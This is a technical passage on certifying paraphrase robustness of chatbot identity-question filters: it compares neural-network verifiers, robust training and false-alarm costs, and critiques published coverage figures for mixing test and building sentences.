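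## Getting larger regions proved: verifiers and training

A tighter verifier can prove more of the regions that are already safe, and robust training can make more regions safe. Neither changes the regions or the embeddings, so coverage stays the same. Certified coverage can rise because more of the regions that contain paraphrases are proved.

### From quick bounds to exact search

In the one-input network from earlier, linear bounds proved the region for every ε below 2, and splitting at zero extended the proof up to 10. Verifiers differ mainly in what they do between those two sizes, where the region is safe but linear bounds can't prove it. ERAN, as Casadio and colleagues used it, stops after computing the bounds. Marabou searches for a counterexample, a vector in the region that the network misclassifies. It represents the network as linear equations plus an on-or-off choice for each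 ReLU. It solves the linear part and tries both cases of a ReLU where the answer depends on them. If every combination is impossible, no counterexample exists.

Branch-and-bound starts with the bounds and splits the problem only if they don't settle the answer. To split, the verifier picks one unit that can be either on or off within the region and computes new bounds for each case. The chosen unit is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter, and the verifier settles many cases long before it has split every unit.

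α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification contest, combines branch-and-bound with bounds that it tunes by gradient ascent. In the one-input example, a slope of 1 for the line below the ReLU would prove the region only up to ε = 1.1, instead of 2 with the best slope.

### How many regions a better verifier recovers

Switching from ERAN to Marabou raised the baseline's verification rate for the medical cubes with ε = 0.05 from 5.00% to 37.96%, but made less difference for the boxes around Polyjuice rewordings. Of all the kinds of medical box, the Polyjuice boxes had the highest share proved with ERAN and the lowest with Marabou.

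Casadio and colleagues also compared four verifiers on one robustly trained medical classifier, using regions built from Polyjuice rewordings.

| Verifier | Shape of region | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | box | 57.36% |
| CORA | zonotope | 55.73% |
| CORA | box | 29.10% |

At least 88.41% of the boxes were safe, so ERAN failed to prove more than a third of the safe boxes and CORA about two-thirds. (Zonotopes are a tighter shape than boxes, so CORA's two rates aren't directly comparable.)

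Marabou and α,β-CROWN are both complete verifiers, so the six-point difference between them probably comes from boxes on which Marabou ran out of time. (Casadio and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that Marabou achieves higher rates than α,β-CROWN, but their own comparison has the opposite result.)

### Proved, refuted or unsettled

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* separates the boxes that a verifier refuted from those it couldn't settle, which a verification rate does not. Casadio and colleagues picked the 1,080 boxes in its safeNLP benchmark at random from their robot and medical boxes. The boxes surround character edits, word edits and Vicuna rewordings, and the classifiers had robust training. Each tool gets 20 seconds per box. These are the results for six of the thirteen tools.

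| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 33 |
| Bright | 278 | 659 | 143 |
| CORA | 258 | 639 | 183 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 257 |

Two tools settled every box and reached the same totals, with 38.7% proved and 61.3% refuted. A better verifier could work faster, but it couldn't prove the 662 refuted boxes, except perhaps a few borderline cases that depend on rounding. Getting those boxes proved requires changing the classifier or the boxes.

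The 38.7% also depends on the mix of datasets, which the contest results don't report separately. If the random selection drew evenly from all the boxes, about three-quarters of the selected boxes come from the robot set, whose boxes are much harder to prove.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove safety using linear bounds without splitting. It found a counterexample in all 662 unsafe boxes but proved only 161 of the 418 safe ones. Counterexamples in these boxes are therefore easy to find, but proving that none exists often requires splitting. An engineer can run the gradient search first and use the slower verifier only on boxes where the search finds no counterexample.

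The time limit also affects whether a region gets proved. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), six tools took between 2.6 and 17.7 seconds to settle one of the safeNLP boxes, and a seventh gave no answer.

A refutation is easier to trust than a proof because the contest organisers check each counterexample, confirming that it lies inside the box and running the network on it. They have no such check for proofs, and requiring tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check remains a long-term goal. The agreement between α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck is some reassurance, since different teams built them, Vibecheck's over two months with an AI coding assistant. But the two tools use some of the same methods and could share a mistake.

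Two other tools, NeuralSAT and nnenum, received 86 and 54 penalties on these boxes. Penalties cover both wrong answers and missing counterexamples, so we can't tell from the totals whether either tool claimed a false proof. A certificate that matters is worth checking with a second verifier.

Verification is this quick only because the classifiers are tiny, with about 4,000 parameters. For another benchmark in the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on six much larger image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds per region. It timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 regions overall, and on 14.33% of regions for the classifier with the most timeouts. An engineer who switches to a larger text classifier for better accuracy may find that the verifier again limits how large the regions can be.

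### Keeping the safe part of a refuted box

One bad corner is enough to refute a whole box, even if the rest of it is safe. Region C from the first example, which runs from 2 to 4 and from 5 to 7, fails because of its corner at (4, 7), but two smaller boxes inside it pass:

- from 2 to 2.9 in the first number and from 5 to 7 in the second
- from 2.9 to 4 in the first number and from 5 to 5.9 in the second.

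The largest sum in each is 9.9, just under the filter's limit of 10. Together they contain all three sentences used to build region C, as well as the test paraphrase "Am I talking to a machine?" at (2.5, 6.5). They leave out "Are you a human or a bot?" at (3, 6). Certified coverage for the whole example rises from 40% to 60% without changing the filter.

This is harder in 30 dimensions, where halving every side once produces over a billion pieces. The engineer would have to cut only the few coordinates that affect the classifier most. Some verifiers can help find the cuts. NNV, another tool in the contest, can compute the complete set of counterexamples in a region instead of a single one. Casadio and colleagues count each box as either proved or not, so a box that is mostly safe counts as unproved in their rates.

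### Training on the worst point in each box

Robust training changes the classifier so that fewer regions contain misclassified vectors. Casadio and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for a point in the region where the classifier does badly, then train the classifier to get that point right.

The search starts at a vector x(0) in the box and repeats

x(t + 1) = proj[x(t) + γ · sign(∇L)].

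Here L is the loss, which is larger when the classifier does worse. The gradient ∇L gives the direction to move each coordinate to increase the loss, and γ is the step length. If a step takes a coordinate outside the box, the projection proj moves it back to the nearest face.

The usual version of the search uses the same step size γ for every coordinate. Casadio and colleagues gave each coordinate its own step size because a box can be wider in some coordinates than in others. For example, the invented box around "Tell me if you are a robot" is 0.6 wide in the first coordinate and 2.2 in the second. With a step of 0.1 in both, the search needs six steps to cross the first width and 22 to cross the second. With steps of one-sixth of each width, it crosses both in six.

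In region C, a search that starts at (2, 5) and moves 0.5 in each coordinate per step reaches the bad corner (4, 7) in four steps. Training then adjusts the filter to accept that corner. With a more complicated network, the search can miss the worst point. Training therefore only makes a proof more likely, and the engineer still has to run the verifier afterwards.

The table shows verification rates before and after training. In each row, Casadio and colleagues trained the classifier on the same kind of region that they then verified.

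| Regions | ERAN: before | ERAN: after | Marabou: before | Marabou: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: word-edit boxes | 1.80% | 10.75% | 11.69% | 45.12% |
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.79% | 18.46% |
| Medical: Polyjuice boxes | 50.09% | 57.36% | 61.57% | 82.24% |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 8.68% | 37.96% | 62.57% |

With Marabou, the verification rate for robot word-edit boxes almost quadruples. If the test perturbations were spread evenly over the boxes, certified coverage would rise from about 6% to 22%. This is a rough guess, since smaller boxes are easier to prove and probably hold fewer perturbations.

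ERAN detects only a small part of the improvement, and its verification rate sometimes falls when the classifier has improved. After training on Polyjuice boxes, ERAN's rate for the medical cubes fell from 5.00% to 2.83%, while Marabou's rose from 37.96% to 57.45%. An engineer using only ERAN might have rejected a classifier that had become safer on those cubes.

Training on a given kind of region usually worked best for proving that kind. Marabou proved the most robot word-edit boxes after training on word edits, and the most cubes after training on cubes. On the medical set, training on Polyjuice boxes gave the highest proved rate for every kind of paraphrase box, including those around typing errors. For the Polyjuice boxes themselves, the rate was 82.24%, compared with 66.22% after training on cubes.

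All these regions surround training sentences, and the training searched the same kinds of region around those sentences. The rates therefore don't measure how often the verifier could prove a box around a sentence added later.

### Adding perturbed sentences to the training data

A simpler approach is data augmentation, which adds the perturbed sentences to the training data without changing the training method. When Casadio and colleagues added Polyjuice rewordings to the medical set, the share of Polyjuice boxes that Marabou verified fell from 61.57% to 38.22%, and the share of cubes fell from 37.96% to 5.77%. Test accuracy fell only from 94.49% to 93.19%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

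The robot results are more mixed than Casadio and colleagues suggest when they write that augmentation decreases the verification rate. Adding character edits to the robot data raised Marabou's rate for every kind of paraphrase box, for example from 4.88% to 8.49% for boxes around all the character edits. Adding word edits left the rate for word-edit boxes almost unchanged, at 11.30%. Both rates are far below the 45.12% from robust training.

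Region C suggests why augmentation does so little. The filter already classifies all three sentences in the region correctly, so training on them again does not push it to correct its output in the empty corner where the proof fails.

### Regions that stay unproved after training

Robust training barely increased the share of the largest regions that could be verified. Casadio and colleagues trained classifiers on the whole-class box and on the boxes around 50, 100, 200 or 250 clusters, then tried to verify all of these regions with each classifier. Verification of the whole-class box always failed. The best rate for cluster boxes on the robot set was 1.33%, the same as the baseline. On the medical set it was 6.00%, or about 15 boxes out of 250, compared with 4.08% for the baseline.

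Training could not realistically make the whole-class box provable, because the cuts had left some of its faces almost exactly on known negative sentences. The robot classifier trained on this box had the same rates as the baseline for every set of clusters, which suggests the training barely changed it.

The results for clusters are less conclusive, because Casadio and colleagues measured them only with ERAN. After training, ERAN proved 0.12% of the robot cubes with ε = 0.05, while Marabou proved 18.46%. Some of the cluster boxes that ERAN failed to prove could likewise be safe. But the cluster boxes are on average two to three times as wide as those cubes, so many probably contain misclassified points. A gradient search for counterexamples would check for such points with little compute.

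Training on small regions worked much better. With ε = 0.005, it raised ERAN's rate from 88.67% to 98.22% on the robot set and from 97.86% to 99.60% on the medical set, but those cubes contain hardly any perturbations.

### The cost in false alarms

Because the regions surround only positive sentences, robust training rewards the classifier for giving the positive answer over a larger area. This can make it flag more sentences that don't belong to the class.

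In the invented example, raising the filter's limit from 10 to 11.5 makes region C provable. All three regions then pass, and certified coverage rises from 40% to 80%. But "Do you like robots?" at (7, 4) has a sum of 11, so the filter now flags it as an identity question.

The filter can avoid this false alarm by weighing the two numbers differently. Suppose it adds the first number to half of the second and requires the result to be below 8.5. The highest values in regions A, B and C are 3.75, 7.75 and 7.5, so all three pass, while "Do you like robots?" scores 9 and is still excluded. Good training would produce a change like this instead of just raising the limit.

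Precision and recall measure how well real training worked. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's sentences that the filter flags. A footnote in Casadio and colleagues' paper swaps the two formulas, but their discussion uses the standard meanings. The table shows results on the ordinary test set for classifiers trained on boxes around character edits, word edits and Vicuna rewordings.

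| Dataset and encoder | Precision: before | Precision: after | Recall: before | Recall: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: Sentence-BERT | 95.68% | 84.97% | 91.29% | 98.63% |
| Robot: GPT-based, 1.3 billion parameters | 96.20% | 63.03% | 87.25% | 99.80% |
| Robot: GPT-based, 2.7 billion parameters | 96.74% | 60.18% | 87.29% | 99.80% |
| Medical: Sentence-BERT | 95.23% | 93.35% | 93.25% | 97.36% |
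| Medical: GPT-based, 1.3 billion parameters | 91.93% | 84.41% | 88.11% | 96.27% |
| Medical: GPT-based, 2.7 billion parameters | 93.25% | 86.03% | 89.29% | 96.56% |

False alarms increase more than the loss of precision suggests. If the robot test set has equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, the share of negatives that the Sentence-BERT filter flags rises from about 4% to 17%. Equal numbers would also imply a baseline accuracy of 93.6%, which matches the reported 93.57%. With the largest encoder, the share rises from about 3% to 66%. That filter is not far from one that flags every sentence, which would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

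Precision would be much lower in a service where few users ask about identity. If one message in a hundred were such a question, the Sentence-BERT filter's precision would fall from about 18% before training to 5% after. Ordinary messages should cause fewer false alarms than the robot set's deliberately confusing negatives, so precision in practice may be higher.

The higher recall is useful even where no certificate applies. On perturbed robot questions, the Sentence-BERT filter's recall rises from 71.86% to 94.66%, so it misses about 5% of them instead of 28%. The company that must disclose its chatbot's identity might accept more false alarms to get higher recall. On the medical set with Sentence-BERT, precision would fall by less than two percentage points and recall would rise by four.

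The loss of accuracy on the robot set appears to depend on what the boxes contain. Training on word-edit boxes alone lowered test accuracy from 93.57% to 92.37%, and adding character edits and Vicuna rewordings to the boxes lowered it to about 90.6%, calculated from the precision and recall above. The wider boxes may be harder to fit around the negative sentences. Many of the robot rewordings had also stopped asking about identity, so the training would have taught the filter to flag sentences it should ignore.

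Image classifiers provide independent evidence that training for larger regions lowers accuracy more. Kaulen trained the same network design for two sizes of cube around images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using a method that combines attacks with interval bounds. Making the cubes four times as wide lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.54% to 57.19% and the share of images classified correctly with a proof from 66.04% to 35.49%.

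An engineer can test whether robust training has done more than make the filter flag more inputs. Adding a constant to the baseline's positive score also raises the margin throughout every region, so more regions pass and more negatives get flagged. The engineer can increase this constant until the baseline has the same precision as the trained classifier, then verify both on the same regions. If the trained classifier has no more proved regions than the adjusted baseline, lowering the baseline's threshold works at least as well as the training.

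## Testing coverage on paraphrases the region was not built from

Robust training and better verifiers raise the share of regions that the verifier proves, but published coverage figures can overstate how many new paraphrases those regions contain. Some figures include regions that the verifier never proved, and others appear to come from testing regions on the same sentences used to set their size.

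### Coverage that counts unproved regions

Casadio and colleagues report that boxes around word edits contain 47.67% of the robot perturbations. They counted a perturbation if it fell inside any box, whether or not the box had been verified, so the figure stayed the same after robust training even though Marabou's verification rate almost quadrupled. Their discussion attributes this coverage to "the verified hyper-rectangles", so a reader could easily mistake the figure for a guarantee.

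As before, multiplying coverage by the verification rate gives a rough estimate of certified coverage. In each row of this table, the classifier was robustly trained on the same kind of region.

| Regions | Coverage | Proved by Marabou | Estimated certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: word-edit boxes | 47.67% | 45.12% | 21.5% |
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 18.46% | 7.1% |
| Medical: Polyjuice boxes | 28.74% | 82.24% | 23.6% |
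| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 62.57% | 17.8% |

The robot boxes have much higher coverage than the medical ones, but the medical boxes come out slightly ahead once proofs count.

These estimates are probably too high, because the boxes that pass tend to be small and contain fewer sentences. In the invented example with regions A, B and C, the same multiplication gives 53%, but certified coverage was 40%. For the robot boxes, the published rates show only that certified coverage is between zero and 47.67%.

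An exact count takes almost no extra work, since the engineer already knows which regions passed and can skip the others. Casadio and colleagues did this in their later experiments, where each box surrounds a mixture of character edits, word edits and Vicuna rewordings. Their best results were 21.65% for the robot set and 70.60% for the medical set. The robot figure is close to the 21.5% estimate above only by coincidence, because the boxes, classifier and test sentences all differ.

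### Test sentences that also built the boxes

The 21.65% is a share of 44,013 robot perturbations, and the 70.60% is a share of 15,530 medical ones. Both totals match the counts Casadio and colleagues give when describing the filter they applied before building boxes.

| Perturbations of positive sentences | Robot | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 14,450 | 4,945 |
| Word edits | 17,340 | 5,934 |
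| Vicuna rewordings | 12,223 | 4,651 |
| Total | 44,013 | 15,530 |

Each sentence has exactly five character edits and six word edits (for 2,890 robot sentences and 989 medical ones), so a fresh batch would have the same size. The matching size is harder to explain for the Vicuna rewordings. Five per sentence would give 14,450 for the robot set and 4,945 for the medical set, but the actual numbers are lower, presumably because some of the model's output was unusable. A second run would be unlikely to fall short by exactly the same amount on both datasets.

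Judging from the totals, the test sentences are very probably the ones used to build the boxes. Casadio and colleagues use the same symbol for both sets, but it stands for a random procedure, so it could also refer to a new draw. They automated these steps in the ANTONIO library, so comparing the strings it saved for building and for testing would settle the question.

If the inference is right, the coverage figures largely follow from how a paraphrase box is defined. A box contains every sentence used to build it, so all the boxes together would contain 100% of the test set. Coverage by the proved boxes alone would then be close to the verification rate, even if no new paraphrase fell inside any box.

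Casadio and colleagues report results for 14 combinations of dataset, encoder and classifier, and in all of them coverage is within 3.1 percentage points of the verification rate. With the baseline medical classifier, for example, Marabou proved 58.71% of the boxes and coverage was 58.82%. In the earlier experiment, which used a different set of perturbations for testing, all the Polyjuice boxes, proved and unproved, together contained only 28.74% of the medical test set.

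### Why the cosine filter raised both figures

The overlap also explains why coverage rose when Casadio and colleagues built the boxes only from perturbations that passed the cosine filter. On the robot set, coverage rose from 19.00% to 21.65% and the verification rate rose from 15.92% to 21.89%. They expected the higher verification rate because the filtered boxes are smaller, but called the higher coverage "somewhat unexpected" because smaller boxes usually hold fewer sentences. They suggested that a more precise shape had made up for the lost volume.

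Multiplying the number of proved boxes by the average number of perturbations used to build each box gives nearly the reported count. This table shows both numbers, with the products calculated from unrounded averages.

| | Robot: unfiltered | Robot: filtered | Medical: unfiltered | Medical: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes proved | 460 | 633 | 698 | 727 |
| Perturbations that built each box | 15.2 | 13.2 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
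| Product | 7,006 | 8,343 | 10,961 | 10,984 |
| Reported inside proved boxes | 8,361 | 9,530 | 10,879 | 10,964 |

The medical products are within 1% of the reported counts. On the robot set, filtering removes about two perturbations from each box but adds 173 proved boxes, each with about 13 perturbations of its own. The expected net gain is 1,338, and the reported gain is 1,169. (The classifier changed as well, because Casadio and colleagues retrained it on the filtered boxes.)

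After filtering, medical coverage is 96.1% of the verification rate, and the filter keeps 96.2% of the medical perturbations. These two percentages should be nearly equal if the boxes surround only the perturbations that passed the filter but the test set still includes the rejected ones.

The rise in coverage is therefore no evidence that filtering helps a box contain new paraphrases. Filtering makes the box smaller, which can exclude unseen sentences but cannot add any. Only a test on fresh sentences can show whether the additional proved boxes make up for any loss.

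### Perturbations inside another sentence's box

The reported robot counts are higher than the products, and the excess gives some evidence about sentences that a box was not built from. Each box was built around at most 16 perturbations, so the 460 proved boxes in the unfiltered case were built around at most 7,360. Since 8,361 perturbations were covered, at least 1,001 must lie in a proved box that belongs to another question.

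If the same perturbations were used to build and test the boxes, we can also find an upper limit. Every box was built from at least five character edits and six word edits, so at least 5,060 of the covered perturbations were used to build the boxes, and at most 3,301 lie in another question's box. The proved boxes therefore contain between 2.7% and 8.5% of the perturbations not used to build them.

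Those perturbations are variants of other questions, so new variants of the 460 questions would probably land inside a proved box more often. But the robot questions closely resemble one another, which makes it easier to land in a neighbour's box than if the questions had been written independently. The medical counts show no comparable excess, as we would expect from queries that have little in common.

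A milder form of the same problem may affect the 47.67% from the earlier experiment. Casadio and colleagues built each robot box from six word edits, then applied every type of edit four times to make the test set. A random edit to a short question has few possible results. "Are you a robot?" has four words to delete, so a test deletion has a one-in-four chance of repeating the deletion that built the box. Changing the tense of its only verb might always give the same string.

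If duplicates stayed in the test set, they could explain the boxes' entire lead in coverage over the cubes with ε = 0.05. The lead is about 4.6 perturbations per sentence, so five repeated strings per sentence that the cubes missed would account for it. The cubes' 38.47% is therefore the safer of the two coverage figures.

### Keeping the building and test sentences apart

An engineer can check whether the test sentences were also used to build the boxes by computing coverage over all the boxes, including the unproved ones. Coverage of exactly 100% almost certainly means that they were. Detecting partial overlap requires comparing the strings or their embeddings.

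Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, used such a comparison to find a leak. Zolfaghari trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a language model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing text. One control gave suspiciously good results, and a search for identical vectors found copies in both the training and the test data. To learn whether the leak had created the result, Zolfaghari had to repeat the test with each group of duplicates kept on one side of the split. The probe still scored almost perfectly, so the leak was not the cause.

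Removing duplicates is necessary but not enough, because variants of one sentence can be different strings and still have nearly identical embeddings. The engineer should choose which sentences to hold out based on what the certificate is meant to cover.

| Test sentences | What their coverage estimates |
|---|---|
| New variants of the sentences inside the regions | Coverage of further edits by the same program or model |
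| Variants of original sentences left out of the building set | Coverage of questions missing from the dataset |
| Questions written by people who did not contribute to the dataset | Coverage of what users write |

Casadio and colleagues already had sentences suitable for the second test, because they perturbed the held-out test set to measure precision and recall. The robot filter trained on filtered boxes recognised 94.12% of the perturbed identity questions, but they do not report how many of these sentences fall inside proved boxes. That coverage figure would be much more informative than the 21.65%, because the original sentences were not used to build the boxes.

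Even in the published figures, recall is much higher than certified coverage. The filter recognises about 94% of perturbed identity questions, but the proofs apply to at most about 22% of the set used to measure coverage, so most of the filter's correct answers have no certificate.

The number of original sentences also affects how precise the estimate is. If 80 of 400 independent paraphrases, one for each of 400 questions, fall inside proved regions, estimated coverage is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 24%. If the 400 paraphrases are instead 16 variants of each of 25 questions, and variants of the same question tend to fall inside or outside together, the sample gives little more information than 25 independent paraphrases, and the interval could run from about 4% to 36%.

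### How many paraphrases a box needs

An engineer can estimate how many paraphrases a box needs without knowing how their embeddings are distributed. Suppose the engineer builds a box from n paraphrases, then draws one more from the same source. The only assumption is that the n + 1 sentences are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to be drawn in any order.

As the earlier calculation showed, the new paraphrase falls outside the box's range in any one coordinate with probability at most 2/(n + 1). That calculation then treated the coordinates as independent. Adding up the probabilities for all d coordinates avoids this assumption and gives

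P(the box misses the next paraphrase) ≤ 2d/(n + 1).

With 30 coordinates and 17 sentences, the bound is 60/18, or about 3.3, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The table gives the number of paraphrases per sentence at which the bound becomes useful.

| Highest acceptable chance of a miss | Paraphrases needed, 30 coordinates | Paraphrases needed, 5 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
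| 50% | 119 | 19 |
| 10% | 599 | 99 |
| 1% | 5,999 | 999 |

The true chance of a miss depends on how the coordinates vary together. A box built from 17 sentences would miss only 11% of new ones if all 30 coordinates rose and fell in step, but about 97% if they were independent, which gives the 3% expected coverage calculated earlier. The bound isn't especially pessimistic in the independent case, where keeping the chance of a miss to 10% would still take about 570 paraphrases.

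The paraphrases must also be of the same kind as the new one. Casadio and colleagues built each box from up to 16 variants, but only five were full rewordings. The bound for a new rewording should use only those five, which gives 60/6, or 10. The typing errors and word edits can only widen the box, so they don't reduce its coverage, but the bound doesn't count them.

Reducing the embeddings to fewer coordinates lowers the requirement, and a classifier may not need all 30. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the activations of 11 language models. They used the labels to choose the most informative directions, and every model did best with two to eight of them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance). For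 GPT-2, AUC was 0.758 with three directions and fell to 0.621 with 32.

Recognising identity questions is a different task, so an engineer would have to repeat the test. Dropping coordinates could also let in more intruders, because the box doesn't limit the discarded directions.

### Choosing a radius from held-out paraphrases

A cube needs far fewer paraphrases if the engineer fixes its shape in advance and uses the sample only to choose its size. Statisticians call this conformal prediction. The engineer collects 99 paraphrases not used to choose the shape, measures the distance from the original sentence to each, and uses the 90th smallest distance as the radius.

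The next paraphrase falls inside this cube with a probability of at least 90%. Among the 99 old distances and the new one, the new distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and the paraphrase is inside if its rank is 90 or lower. In general, using the kth smallest of n distances gives a probability of at least

k/(n + 1).

Nine paraphrases are enough for 90% coverage if the engineer sets the region's radius to the largest of their distances from the original. The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the formula because each paraphrase contributes only its distance.

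The 90% is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. With 99 paraphrases, a particular cube usually holds between about 83% and 95% of future paraphrases. To be 95% confident that the cube holds at least 90% of them, the engineer should use the 95th smallest distance instead of the 90th.

The same method can enlarge a paraphrase box while keeping its proportions. The engineer builds the box from one set of paraphrases and uses a second set for calibration. If the box has centre c and half-width hⱼ in coordinate j, a calibration paraphrase z gets the score

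s(z) = the largest value of |zⱼ − cⱼ|/hⱼ over all coordinates j.

This is the factor by which the box must grow to include z. The invented box around "Are you a robot?" and its three valid variants is centred at (2.5, 2.25), with half-widths of 0.6 and 0.45. It must grow by a factor of 2.78 to reach "r u an machine" at (1.0, 3.5). The table ranks the five test paraphrases by this factor. The filter gives the same answer throughout the box as long as the largest sum is below 10.

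| Paraphrase that sets the size | Factor | Chance of holding the next one | Largest sum | Proved? | Known intruders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a robt?" | 0.78 | 1/6 (17%) | 5.6 | yes | 0 |
| "r u an machine" | 2.78 | 2/6 (33%) | 7.7 | yes | 0 |
| "Am I texting a real human?" | 4.83 | 3/6 (50%) | 9.8 | yes | 1 |
| "Are you a human or a bot?" | 8.33 | 4/6 (67%) | 13.5 | no | 2 |
| "Am I talking to a machine?" | 9.44 | 5/6 (83%) | 14.7 | no | 3 |

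The largest box here that passes verification and contains no unwanted sentences has a one-in-three chance of containing the next paraphrase. The box with a 50% chance also passes, but it contains "Are you a doctor?" Any box with a chance above 50% fails verification. An engineer can use calibration to find how large the box needs to be, but calibration doesn't affect whether a box of that size can be proved.

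The real robot data look no easier. Cubes with ε = 0.05 contain fewer than 40% of the perturbations, and most of these cubes already fail verification. Cubes large enough to contain 90% would be even harder to verify.

The engineer can also first find the largest box that passes, then count how many held-out paraphrases it contains. The held-out sentences must not influence the choice of box. If the engineer tries several ranks and keeps the best one that can be proved, the stated probability no longer applies exactly, because the choice of rank depended on the calibration sentences.

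Collecting 99 paraphrases for each of 2,890 robot questions would take more than 286,000 sentences. An alternative that takes only 99 is to choose 99 of the questions at random, collect one new paraphrase of each, and use a single factor for all the boxes. The 90% then applies to a random paraphrase of a random question, so paraphrases of some questions may fall outside their boxes much more often than one time in ten.

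The engineer could estimate how often the filter recognises a new paraphrase without a proof, by running it on the held-out paraphrases. Recall on the perturbed robot questions, 94.12%, was also measured without one. The proof adds a guarantee for every sentence that falls inside the region, including any that someone found while searching for ways to fool the filter. It gives no protection against someone who searches outside the region.

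### When users phrase things differently

The box bound and the conformal radius both hold only if the next paraphrase comes from the same source as the sample. A company that calibrates its regions on Vicuna rewordings gets a probability that a region will contain the next Vicuna rewording, but its users may write quite differently.

The R-U-A-Robot grammar shows how large this difference can be. It recognised fewer than half of the identity questions from new crowdworkers, while a test set drawn from the grammar itself would have indicated complete coverage.

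Without data on the new phrasing, the engineer can only calculate a worst case. If a share w of users' paraphrases comes from some other source and the region holds 90% of the rest, total coverage is at least

0.9 × (1 − w).

With w = 0.3, the guaranteed minimum is 63%, even though the measured figure was 90%. The formula does not cover deliberate attackers, because they can try new wordings until one falls outside every region.

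To detect changes in phrasing after deployment, the engineer can regularly have people label a random sample of user messages, then measure what share of the real identity questions falls inside proved regions. The sample should include messages the filter did not flag, because the questions it misses are likely to have the least familiar wording. If coverage falls well below the original figure, the regions need new paraphrases, and any region that grows as a result needs a new proof.

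### Two tests of probes on reworded text

Two 2026 studies tested whether probes trained on a model's activations still work when the text is reworded. Differences in study design explain much of the seemingly sharp disagreement between their results.

Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. A probe then classified activations by which version produced them. On the original questions, its AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model. On 106 reworded questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, only slightly better than chance. Replacing individual words lowered the AUC about as much as changing the sentence structure or translating the question into another language and back.

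Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depended on surface phrasing, but the experiment can't establish that rewording caused the drop. The fine-tuned versions in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings, because Zolfaghari had lost access to the original computing environment, and there is no score for those versions on the original questions.

This matters because fine-tuning itself changes the activations in ways a probe can detect. A probe could distinguish two versions trained on unrelated random data with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00. A probe that had partly learned to detect such changes might fail on newly trained versions even if the questions stayed the same. The original probes also scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on exam questions from another dataset, which would be surprising if they relied on the wording of the training questions.

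Cho and colleagues obtained a much better result with paraphrased answers. They used five variants of each answer to 817 questions and put all the material for each question in either the training set or the test set. The AUC on unseen paraphrases was 0.926, within the 0.80 to 0.97 range that their probes reached on the original answers across 11 models.

When trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their probes did poorly on three other datasets, with average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets raised the average AUCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. Engineers therefore have a reason to collect identity questions from several sources instead of generating more variants from one.

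Neither study measured whether a paraphrase fell inside a region, so coverage could be very low even with an AUC of 0.926. Zolfaghari also tested probes on telling two models apart, and Cho and colleagues tested theirs on telling true answers from false ones. Both tasks differ from recognising what a user is asking.

### What a certificate should report

Casadio and colleagues recommend publishing the verification rate together with the region's type, volume, coverage and embedding error, and the perturbations used to build it. The problems with their own figures suggest that more should be reported. Most of the additions are counts that an engineer already has or can compute without rerunning the verifier.

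| What to report | What its omission can hide |
|---|---|
| The exact encoder, rotation and reduction | That the deployed system maps sentences to different vectors from the ones in the proof |
| The shape of the regions and their widths relative to the spread of the embeddings | That the regions are too small to hold more than a few typing errors |
| The number of regions proved, refuted and unsettled, with the verifier and time limit | Whether a low rate comes from misclassified points or from a verifier that gave up |
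| Certified coverage, counted over proved regions only | That much of the coverage comes from regions with no guarantee |
| How the building, calibration and test sentences were kept apart | That high coverage follows from testing a box on its own sentences |
| Coverage for each kind of paraphrase, including human-written ones | That typing errors make up most of the total while full rewordings fall outside |
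| The number of original sentences behind the test set | That thousands of variants come from a few questions, so the estimate is imprecise |
| The share of paraphrases that people accepted as valid | That some regions are large only because they include sentences with another meaning |
| Intruders found in proved regions, the number of regions proved and the search method | That a low error rate comes from dividing by unproved regions or from a weak search |
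| Precision and recall on ordinary messages | That the classifier became easier to verify by flagging far more sentences |
| The source and date of the test sentences | That users now phrase their questions differently from the sample |
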